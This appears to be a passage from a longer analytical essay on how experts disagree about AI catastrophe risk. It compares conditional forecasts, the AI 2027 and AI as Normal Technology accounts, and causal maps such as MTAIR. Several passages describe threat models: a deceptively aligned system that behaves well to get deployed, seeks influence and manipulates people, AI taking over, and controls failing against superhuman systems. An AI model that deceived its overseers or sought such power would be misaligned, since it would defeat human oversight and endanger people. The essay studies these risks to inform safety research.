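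If this difference is real, a reference model needs more than one node for warnings. A visible disaster and the gradual exclusion of people from banking or voting might be evidence of similar dangers but provoke very different responses. An authoritarian government could also cause the exclusion deliberately, by using AI to restrict its citizens' movements, without any AI system seeking power. Researchers could separate an event's value as evidence from the effect of people's response to it by asking for a second estimate that assumes AI systems behave the same way but nobody notices.

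Questions about deliberate measures come closer to testing a causal link. A survey asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, both on current trajectories and if people took pragmatic steps to reduce them. On current trajectories, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* reports that with the pragmatic steps, only five remained above 10%, namely dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. As a group, the experts seem to think that protective measures would reduce many kinds of risk, though the group figures don't show how many individuals think so.

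### Forecasting on each other's trees

All the raters in *Conditional Trees* had to use the same list of events, even if they would have divided up the subject differently. Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the study, and Rajashree Agrawal discuss this problem in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. They argue that people often disagree because they think in different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their understanding of a topic. They also think experts on emerging technologies disagree about causal mechanisms as well as probabilities.

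Their example has two people, Arjun and Bernice, who are asked how well a government will handle two crises. Arjun thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so the two questions are almost the same to him. Bernice needs both questions because she thinks a government might handle one crisis well and the other badly. A diagram with a single node for competence would leave out distinctions that matter to Bernice, while one with a node for each crisis would hide the common cause Arjun has in mind.

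Hickman and Agrawal suggest that two people each draw a tree and then forecast on the other's. Where their forecasts differ, they can work out whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or how closely it relates to other events. Either may also find a factor they had never considered and want to add it. Hickman and Agrawal point out that people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to produce their own.

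For AI risk, this would directly test whether a skeptic could express her view just by changing the numbers on a concerned expert's tree. The concerned expert would also need to try the skeptic's tree, because a skeptic who had spent years reading concerned authors might find the other side's tree easier to use than the concerned expert would.

*Conditional Trees* came close to running half of this test. Judging by the codes on the questions, one interviewee supplied three of the events: the cut-offs by 2030, the million deaths by 2050 and the absence of aligned AGI by 2070. Both groups ranked the cut-offs highest among the 2030 events. For later dates, the superforecasters ranked the million deaths highest, while the experts, who were not asked about those deaths, ranked the absence of aligned AGI highest. Both groups could therefore use parts of one person's tree, though not always the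 same parts. But only three of the 24 interviewees were superforecasters, so the concerned experts had little chance to forecast on a tree that a skeptic had drawn.

Hickman and Agrawal have tested only a small part of their idea. In a session at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, half the participants wrote intermediate questions about how common same-sex marriage would be in 2050. The other half rated how informative these questions and a language model's questions were, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative. People can evidently find value in questions they did not think of themselves, but the session did not test whether exchanging whole trees reveals the source of a disagreement.

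### Fast progress and the time to adapt

A larger and more recent set of conditional forecasts includes the forecasters' reasons. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP*. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

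The table gives the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They therefore seem to share a causal link from the speed of progress to the risk, including the intermediate step of having less time to adapt. The difference in risk alone would not establish that they see speed as a cause, since rapid progress might also be a sign of weak regulation. The written reasons make this better evidence of a shared causal link than any of the relative risks in *Conditional Trees*.

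The forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill 10% of the population. Some expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules before then. Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about whether warning events lead to such rules when they discussed COVID-19 and nuclear accidents.

The panel's other forecasts suggest that the two groups roughly agree about whether warnings will happen. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups also gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A survey could measure the disputed link between warnings and reduced risk by asking how likely such restrictions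 would be after a major accident, and how much they would then reduce the risk.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, applied the same scenarios to AI's benefits. The median expert forecast that US life expectancy would reach 85 by 2100 if progress was slow and 95 if it was rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would soon greatly reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because they blamed those deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems. Several others thought AI could reduce the deaths by alleviating poverty. Both groups attributed the deaths at least partly to poverty, but they seemed to disagree about whether AI would affect it.

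The disagreement over how AI relates to other dangers is more clearly about causal structure. In the ninth wave, the median expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and about 30% if it was slow. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI routes were substantial risks in their own right. In a causal diagram, the first group would draw arrows from AI to dangers such as pandemics and war, while the second would omit some of those arrows or make them weak. The two groups might also classify the same event differently, for example if AI gave limited help to someone who started a pandemic. A reference model would need to state how much AI must contribute before a catastrophe counts as AI-related.

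## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: similar forecasts, different causes

Carlsmith and the superforecasters worked from the same premises but reached very different overall probabilities. Experts can also make much the same forecasts while holding different causal theories. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", published within two weeks of each other in April 2025, are the best-documented example.

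*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's argument, Thomas Larsen, and the blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo published a five-year forecast of AI progress in 2021, and in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recounts how much of it came true.

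The rival account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They object to visions of the future that treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

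### What the rivals agree on

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Over two days they tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until all six accepted it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

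Much of the statement concerns the years before "strong AGI", by which the six mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They wrote that by 2027 or 2028, AI systems might outscore human experts on every benchmark the leading companies were then reporting, but that at the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with most people still in work.

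Both sides also agreed that nobody had solved alignment. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, keep it from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and develop controls that work even if alignment stays unsolved. The policies they both support include independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

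*AI 2027* accepts that AI will be a normal technology until systems come close to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology, and that their own view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

The two sides had different reasons for doubting that strong AGI would arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon. The *AI 2027* authors thought it would more likely than not arrive within a decade, and they "only barely" agreed that it wouldn't arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. When they published *AI 2027* seven months earlier, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. Kokotajlo could hardly have signed the 2029 forecast then, although his causal model was the same.

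### The two causal chains

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology are both explicitly causal accounts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe the two as "very different causal understandings" of how technology will affect society. They consider the causal framework, rather than any particular forecast, the core of their own thesis.

The causal chain in *AI 2027* starts inside an AI company, where AI systems take over the programming and then the rest of the research, so each generation builds a better successor faster than people could. The systems come to outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and then become superintelligent. If they have aims that nobody intended, the safeguards that worked on weaker systems fail, and people lose control.

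Narayanan and Kapoor expect several slow stages between a new capability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives a large language model as an example of a method, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and people who make simple apps with AI as examples of early adopters.

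Each stage has its own speed limit, which a better model does not remove. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives the example of new medical treatments, which can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, not when a lab develops it, so society also has many chances to intervene along the way.

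### Self-improvement and control

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan accepted that AI companies could achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thought this might greatly improve qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. But he argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence are distinct, and that none of them implies any of the others.

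For example, he thinks existing models could already transform the economy, but people would need a couple of decades to integrate them and change the relevant rules. Superintelligence faces a different limit, because some tasks can't be done much better with more intelligence. No amount of intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, since small errors in a chaotic system grow too fast. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on them. In his view, anyone who expects self-improvement to produce superintelligence automatically has left out a step in the causal chain.

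The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems can be controlled without being aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is possible, not particularly hard, and doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. In the Asterisk statement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree that controls other than alignment can help with weaker systems, but they expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important.

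This stems from a dispute about how AI progress affects people's abilities. Narayanan argues that better AI also makes its users more capable, so the relevant race is between people with AI tools and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can win it if they refuse to let AI systems act alone in dangerous roles. He thinks AI systems owning and running companies would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity, even if the systems were aligned, so he wants laws and politics to prevent it.

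*AI 2027* also predicts that AI will make people more productive, but only for a while. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, human help adds little to the work.

### What each side thinks the dispute is about

Alexander published a long response to *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most of it talked past them, because the cruxes he identified were quite different from theirs. Alexander was surprised that they hardly mentioned self-improvement, which he saw as central. They said little about it because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so better technical design cannot remove them.

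Self-improvement is a crux for both sides, but a much weaker one for Narayanan and Kapoor. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. In his talk, Narayanan also names self-improvement as one way the future could break with the past and make the framework invalid.

Another misunderstanding concerns what "human ability" means. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of how well it can be done. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people's performance at most tasks depends on learning and tools, including AI, and not on biology. They compare AI systems with people who use AI, while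 Alexander's argument is about the limits of the human brain. They read his response several times and still could not tell where they disagreed with him.

The *AI 2027* team objects in turn that Narayanan and Kapoor won't describe the world of 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose, and call their account "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes it harder to tell what kind of disagreement the two sides have. Someone who accepted that strict limits on AI systems would keep people safe, but expected companies to abandon them under commercial pressure, would disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor only about a probability. The *AI 2027* team also disagrees with them about causes, because it expects controls to fail against superhuman systems even if people try to maintain them.

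### One model with disputed links, or two models?

The two papers clearly fail the intervention test on automating AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that capabilities would then rise rapidly, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that better models would still go through the same slow stages before they had an effect. If strong AGI never arrives, both expect AI to spread gradually through the economy. They therefore share much of a causal model, and the table lists the links around strong AGI that they dispute.

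| Possible link | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research leads to superintelligence | Yes, through rapid gains in capability | No, because important limits lie outside the system |
| Lack of real-world data holds back AI progress | Probably a little | Yes, enough to prevent strong AGI from emerging in a lab |
| Better AI helps people stay ahead of AI systems | Only until the systems no longer need people | Yes, if people keep control of how they use AI |
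| Greater capability makes controls fail | Yes, once systems become superhuman | No, if people limit the power they give AI systems |

Some of these disputes are about the size of an effect that both sides recognise. In mid-2026 AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its forecasting model. Lifland guessed that properly accounting for a shortage of data would lengthen his timelines "a bit". A co-author allowed for unknown bottlenecks in AI research by making a quarter of simulated takeoffs last at least six months. Both adjustments represent the kind of limits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, but they add months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades.

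The group's model also treats some stages in less detail. In one method, the group predicts a leading AI company's revenue directly from how capable its models are, while acknowledging that other things affect revenue too. Narayanan and Kapoor would put products and adoption between capability and revenue. They also think regulation and the habits of organisations can change adoption while capability stays the same, so the two accounts differ in structure as well as detail.

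The two sides disagree about what the nodes mean, which is a bigger obstacle to drawing one diagram. *AI 2027* treats strong AGI as a kind of AI system that a company could build. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a joint property of a system and its environment, which could develop only through feedback from the real world. They also regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Before asking both sides how strongly self-improvement causes superintelligence, a researcher would have to replace "superintelligence" with an outcome both could recognise, such as AI systems that run most large companies without human supervision.

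Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two accounts risks producing an inconsistent "hodgepodge". If their own account is wrong, they expect it to be wrong as a whole rather than in parts. Some mixtures are inconsistent. For example, it would be odd to expect strong AGI next year but also decades of slow adoption because AI systems are unreliable and can't adapt to new work. Systems with those weaknesses wouldn't count as strong AGI.

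But Narayanan and Kapoor also think someone can coherently accept their economic argument without their safety argument. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in 2026, agreeing that AI would change the labour market slowly while worrying much more about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that the two arguments have different foundations. Their labour argument rests on slow adoption. A criminal can cause harm without waiting for a large organisation to change how it works, so their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

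At least up to strong AGI, the evidence therefore fits a single causal diagram with disputed links better than two entirely separate models. Beyond that point, the two sides disagree about which nodes belong in the diagram.

### Policies that don't require a shared model

People can support the same policy for different causal reasons. *AI 2027* supports transparency from companies partly out of fear that AI systems could improve themselves rapidly in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, but they think the public needs information about AI systems in any case. Shared support for transparency is therefore little evidence of agreement about self-improvement.

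The same caution applies to *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to live alongside AI systems in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to develop that arrangement. In a note of the same title introducing a Chinese version, Yuan (2026) highlights the paper's argument that the United States and China both want to keep their capacity for self-determination.

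Someone who fears a superintelligence and someone who mainly fears careless automation by governments could both accept these goals. The RAND paper could therefore help researchers choose a final outcome for a reference model, such as whether people keep meaningful control over their future. It also proposes one causal link, from international stability to coexistence with AI. However, the paper is a proposal for common ground, and opponents have not signed it as they did the joint statement.

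### What 2026 did to the shared forecasts

Some of the joint forecasts were soon out of date. The six authors had expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result from an internal language model about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. By mid-October the company had published hundreds of mathematical findings. According to Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, many of them solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or centuries.

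The six had also thought that, before strong AGI, AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods. By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues saw "mounting evidence" that teams of AI agents could do this on certain tasks. They wrote this in an otherwise critical review of Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt.

The forecast that AI would remain unreliable did better. In July, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models on two benchmarks had risen sharply over roughly two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes giving consistent results, handling small changes and avoiding disastrous mistakes.

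AI Futures, which published *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines in response to the year's progress. Early in the year, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In its mid-year update, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

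In one of the group's methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Evidence about how much AI speeds up programming at these companies therefore directly changes his forecast of when the rest of the chain will begin.

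Such news should make little difference to Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They wrote in 2025 that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model should not win people over to their view, and that a new breakthrough should not put people off it. This is further evidence that the disagreement is structural, since the same news changes one side's view and not the other's.

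Technical milestones do matter to some other experts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, skeptical colleagues would have said they would start to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he criticises people who respond by choosing a new milestone. His criticism applies less directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose framework does not depend on those milestones. But Narayanan did say in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, with possible exceptions in narrow domains. The mathematical results of the next few months count against that claim, but they fit his other claim, that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, since people and computers can check a proof.

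The scenario's social predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. AI Futures counts the scenario's mid-2026 section as more of a miss, because China did not appear to have consolidated its AI projects as described. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which they called eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged. A good record on capabilities is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right about the later parts of the causal chain, where the two sides disagree most.

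Future forecasts may be harder to compare because AI Futures now assumes in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts include the laws and institutions they expect to shape AI's effects, so the two groups could give different dates without disagreeing about any causal link.

### Whether other experts divide the same way

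Field's survey suggests that the divide extends beyond these few authors. Respondents in the cluster that sees AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think of future systems as more like species than tools, a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The "tool" cluster does not fit their position well either, because its members tended to trust that AI could be switched off, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping control will take hard political work.

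The clusters are also looser than their labels suggest. On a scale where 3 is neutral, Field's industry respondents gave an average of 3.5 to the statement that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 3.4 to the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs. As a group, they leaned slightly towards both, though one person could hardly hold both views. Some respondents may not have a settled causal model, and a researcher who assigned everyone to one of two models would invent opinions for them.

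Field concludes that the skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Only 21% of the respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Of these, 29% agreed that AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

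The data support that conclusion only weakly. If everyone answered, about 23 people knew instrumental convergence well, and only about seven of them agreed with the "tool" statement. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its risks, so concern could cause familiarity. That explanation is more likely because most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

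Field also ran an experiment that could have separated the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including a passage on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the readings changed respondents' opinions much. The experiment does not rule out unfamiliarity as a cause, because a short reading may not be enough to teach a new concept and only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past it. But unfamiliarity cannot explain the views of Narayanan and Kapoor, who have debated Kokotajlo and Lifland in person and still reject the claim that self-improvement leads to superintelligence.

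## Maps of the debate that include every side's hypotheses

Several researchers have tried to fit rival views of AI risk into a single diagram, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing their account with that of *AI 2027*. An early example, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), combined published arguments about how a self-improving AI system could seize control. Later diagrams also included the views of people who expected AI to develop in other ways.

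### A map of open questions

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a map of the debate, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, to help researchers find where they disagreed. It contains 15 hypotheses, written as questions, along with scenarios and research approaches. Readers answer a question yes or no, or defer it, and then follow the arrows.

One question on the map is whether the first AGI will act like a single agent pursuing a goal. People who answer yes have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a proof that a system is safe. People who answer no may expect "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems together do the work of an AGI. This resembles the automated corporation described by Garfinkel, who commented on a draft of the map. The map gives this view its own branch, whereas in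 Carlsmith's chain someone who holds it can only lower a probability.

The map represents the views of people outside the field less fully. Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, including that people will deploy AI where a failure could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor don't take that for granted, since their safety argument depends on people keeping AI systems out of dangerous roles. The map also leaves out deliberate misuse. One reader pointed out that it omits the question of whether AI developers will be careful by default, and one of the map's authors agreed that this was a crux.

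Some arrows are missing for practical reasons. A reader who suggested another one was told that the connection wasn't strong enough for the diagram's "clutter budget". A published map may therefore leave out an influence that its authors knew about and accepted, because there wasn't enough space.

### From a drawing to software

In the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander set out to turn this map into a model that could calculate probabilities. They presented the project in a series of posts in 2021 and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). They grouped the nodes into modules on subjects such as the routes to advanced AI, the speed of progress, safety research and ways things could go wrong. Many nodes represent cruxes, and the design lets users enter their own probabilities or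 use an expert's.

An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node should change the estimate for another. Some arrows are also causal, but the team did not intend the whole diagram as a causal model. For example, arrows lead from a module of analogies, including one with human evolution, to the modules on AI progress. Someone who finds the evolutionary analogy convincing might expect faster progress, but changing that person's mind would not slow progress. A researcher who wanted a causal model would have to remove such arrows.

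### One path to catastrophe

*Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence* covers the last part of the model. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the team's term for AI so capable that it would probably transform the world. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is enough power to overcome any opposition.

One path starts with a "mesa-optimiser", a system that has acquired its own goal in training. Natural selection similarly favoured reproduction but produced humans, who also pursue pleasure when it doesn't help them reproduce. The table lists the steps on this path to catastrophe.

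| Node | Meaning | Other influences on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimiser is deceptively aligned | A system with its own goal behaves well so that people will deploy it | Covered in a separate module |
| HLMI has deceptive inner alignment failure | The same is true of an HLMI | None shown in this part |
| HLMI exhibits influence seeking | It gathers resources or skills for manipulating people | How far it acts like an agent, and whether influence helps with most goals |
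| Lead project pursues DSA | The leading AI project tries to gain a decisive advantage | People in the project may direct an aligned system to do this |
| Lead project achieves DSA | It succeeds | The size of its lead, and whether governments or rival AI systems stop it |
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | The project with the advantage is misaligned and causes an existential catastrophe | The fault may lie with the AI system or with the people directing it |

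Deception also contributes to catastrophe by making misbehaviour harder to notice, so people are less likely to correct the system in time. In a premise chain, forecasters would have to allow for this second effect when estimating the later steps.

Some nodes contain calculations. One module estimates whether a project could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, by coming to produce more than half of the world's output. Suppose a project starts with 1% of the world economy and doubles every three months relative to everyone else. It starts at 1/99 the size of the rest, so it needs about 6.6 doublings, or 20 months, to overtake them. In the model, it succeeds if its lead over its rivals is longer than 20 months. The team treats this as a lower bound on the chance of a takeover, because a project might take control without producing half of the world's output, as Hitler gained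 control of Germany through politics without first owning half its economy.

The model also helps locate the dispute between Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner over disempowerment. Aschenbrenner's point about rival powers belongs at the node for whether anything stops the leading project. Carlsmith's scenario of many competing systems leaving humans powerless fits a separate group of outcomes called "loss of control", in which no project gains a decisive advantage. In one of these outcomes, many systems pursue flawed measures of what people want until civilisation goes irreversibly off course. In another, people use AI to compete with one another and destroy most of what they value, without any AI being misaligned.

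### Who checked the structure

The team based the structure mainly on published work and its own understanding, with feedback from other researchers. Three of the people it thanked, Kokotajlo, Nanda and Garfinkel, also reviewed Carlsmith's argument. Garfinkel gave one of the lower estimates, so at least one relative skeptic commented on the project, though being thanked doesn't mean he accepted the diagram.

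The series page, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, describes readers' comments as a form of expert elicitation. But the posts appeared on forums devoted largely to AI safety, so the comments could not replace asking a balanced group of skeptics and concerned experts. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* asked readers how to proceed with a more formal process, which was still being planned.

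Skeptics might have objected to the omissions the team itself listed. The loss-of-control section ignores the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control, which is a serious gap because the superforecasters' low totals depended heavily on containment. The section also leaves out worlds in which some advanced systems are aligned and others are not, although Levinstein had wanted more attention to the balance of power between them. Finally, the team thought its logic was too binary because it separated outcomes too sharply and treated causes as too certain to produce them.

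### Carlsmith's argument as one view among several

In 2023 members of the project published a working model centred on Carlsmith's six premises. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls these premises the "inside view", because they divide the risk into steps. The model also includes "outside views", which compare AI risk with other cases. One uses the analogy of humans displacing other species, and others use the record of past predictions about technology or human extinction.

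Users decide how much weight to give each view. If someone gets 5% from the premises and 1% from the outside views, and gives the premises three times as much weight, a simple weighted average is (3 × 5% + 1%) ÷ 4, or 4%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give 3%.

The outside views let the model include skepticism that is hard to draw as a causal arrow. Some people can't find a specific flaw in the case for AI catastrophe but distrust long, abstract arguments about the future. They might accept every link in Carlsmith's diagram and still give its conclusion little weight. The model's developers suspect this distrust explains part of the persistent gap between superforecasters and the AI safety community.

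But averaging the two views combines only their conclusions, so the 4% in the example doesn't correspond to any account of how a catastrophe would happen. The developers thought it practically impossible to merge inside and outside views "in any deep way".

The model also poorly represents people who reject Carlsmith's steps. Users can compare his reviewers' estimates, but a few results appear as "null" because the reviewers were reluctant to accept his way of dividing the problem, so the people with the strongest structural objections have no estimate in the comparison. The developers hoped to add rival inside views, such as one in which survival requires several things to go right, but at that stage the model contained only Carlsmith's. Workshop participants also found some of his steps awkward. For example, they thought the step involving a trillion dollars of damage didn't fit a quiet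 takeover through manipulation and economic pressure well.

### Extracting causal models with language models

Valentin Meyer estimates in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis, that building such models by hand takes 200 to 400 expert-hours for each argument. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) proposes using language models instead, in a two-stage system called AMTAIR.

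First, a language model reads a text and lists its factors and the influences between them. If a passage says that AGI will lead to rapid self-improvement, which could produce power-seeking systems that threaten humanity, the output is a chain of four nodes. People can check this structure before the second stage, in which the software writes a question for each probability the diagram needs and a language model answers it. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and each additional cause doubles that number.

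The chapter *AMTAIR* applies this to Carlsmith's report. The resulting map has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and completing it meant answering over 100 probability questions. Carlsmith gives only six main probabilities, so the language model was instructed to "estimate" many of the others. For example, it put the chance that developers deploy a possibly misaligned system at 90% if incentives are strong and the system is deceptive, and at 30% if neither is true. These estimates may be plausible, but they aren't evidence of what Carlsmith believes.

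Even numbers that do come from Carlsmith can be attached to the wrong step. The extracted model gives a 20.8% chance of human disempowerment and a 95% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Together these imply about a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the model lists 5%. Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is 5.4%. The language model seems to have used the probability of an earlier step instead, since 20.8% is the product of his first three premises, before any AI system has done damage.

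Meyer's evidence of accuracy is preliminary. Two people experienced in argument analysis, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, independently extracted models from another paper, on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They each took four to six hours, while the software took under two minutes. Their two models had nearly identical causal structures, but some of the probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer reports that the software's models matched human versions well on the main causal chain, but gives no score for the match and leaves systematic testing to future work.

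The two readers agreed about what one paper claims, which two people can do even if both think the paper is wrong. Their results therefore don't test the hypothesis that experts share a causal diagram but disagree about the numbers. In *Discussion*, Meyer expects experts to agree more about causal structure than about probabilities, but presents this as a theoretical expectation. Testing it would require extracting causal models from opposing texts, such as *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, and comparing their arrows. Someone would first have to decide whether "superintelligence" is the same node in both.

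### Why a map that fits everyone proves little

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes disagreement about both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the numbers in them as a key challenge. A sufficiently inclusive map can accommodate both kinds of disagreement. If an expert says a factor is missing, the mapmaker can add it, and an expert who rejects a factor can set its probability or its effect to zero. No expert's answer could then contradict the map, so the fact that it fits everyone is not evidence that they share a causal model.

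Suppose a mapmaker puts the nodes in order and draws an arrow from each one to every later one. By the chain rule, the diagram can then reproduce any set of probabilities, because each node's probability can depend on every node before it. A diagram rules something out only if some arrows are missing. One with 23 nodes and no loops can have up to 23 × 22 ÷ 2, or 253, arrows. Meyer's version of Carlsmith's argument has 29, and each of the 224 missing arrows represents a claim that one factor does not directly influence another. If experts independently left out the same arrows because they thought those influences didn't exist, that would be much better evidence of a shared model.

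MTAIR's map can represent the views of two experts who don't agree on any route to catastrophe. One might think the only danger is AI systems that seek power, and the other might think it is people using obedient AI to compete destructively. Each would give the other's route a probability of zero. If a researcher used the combined map as a reference model, lay people who mentioned only one of these routes would seem to have missed something, even though one of the experts would consider their answer complete.

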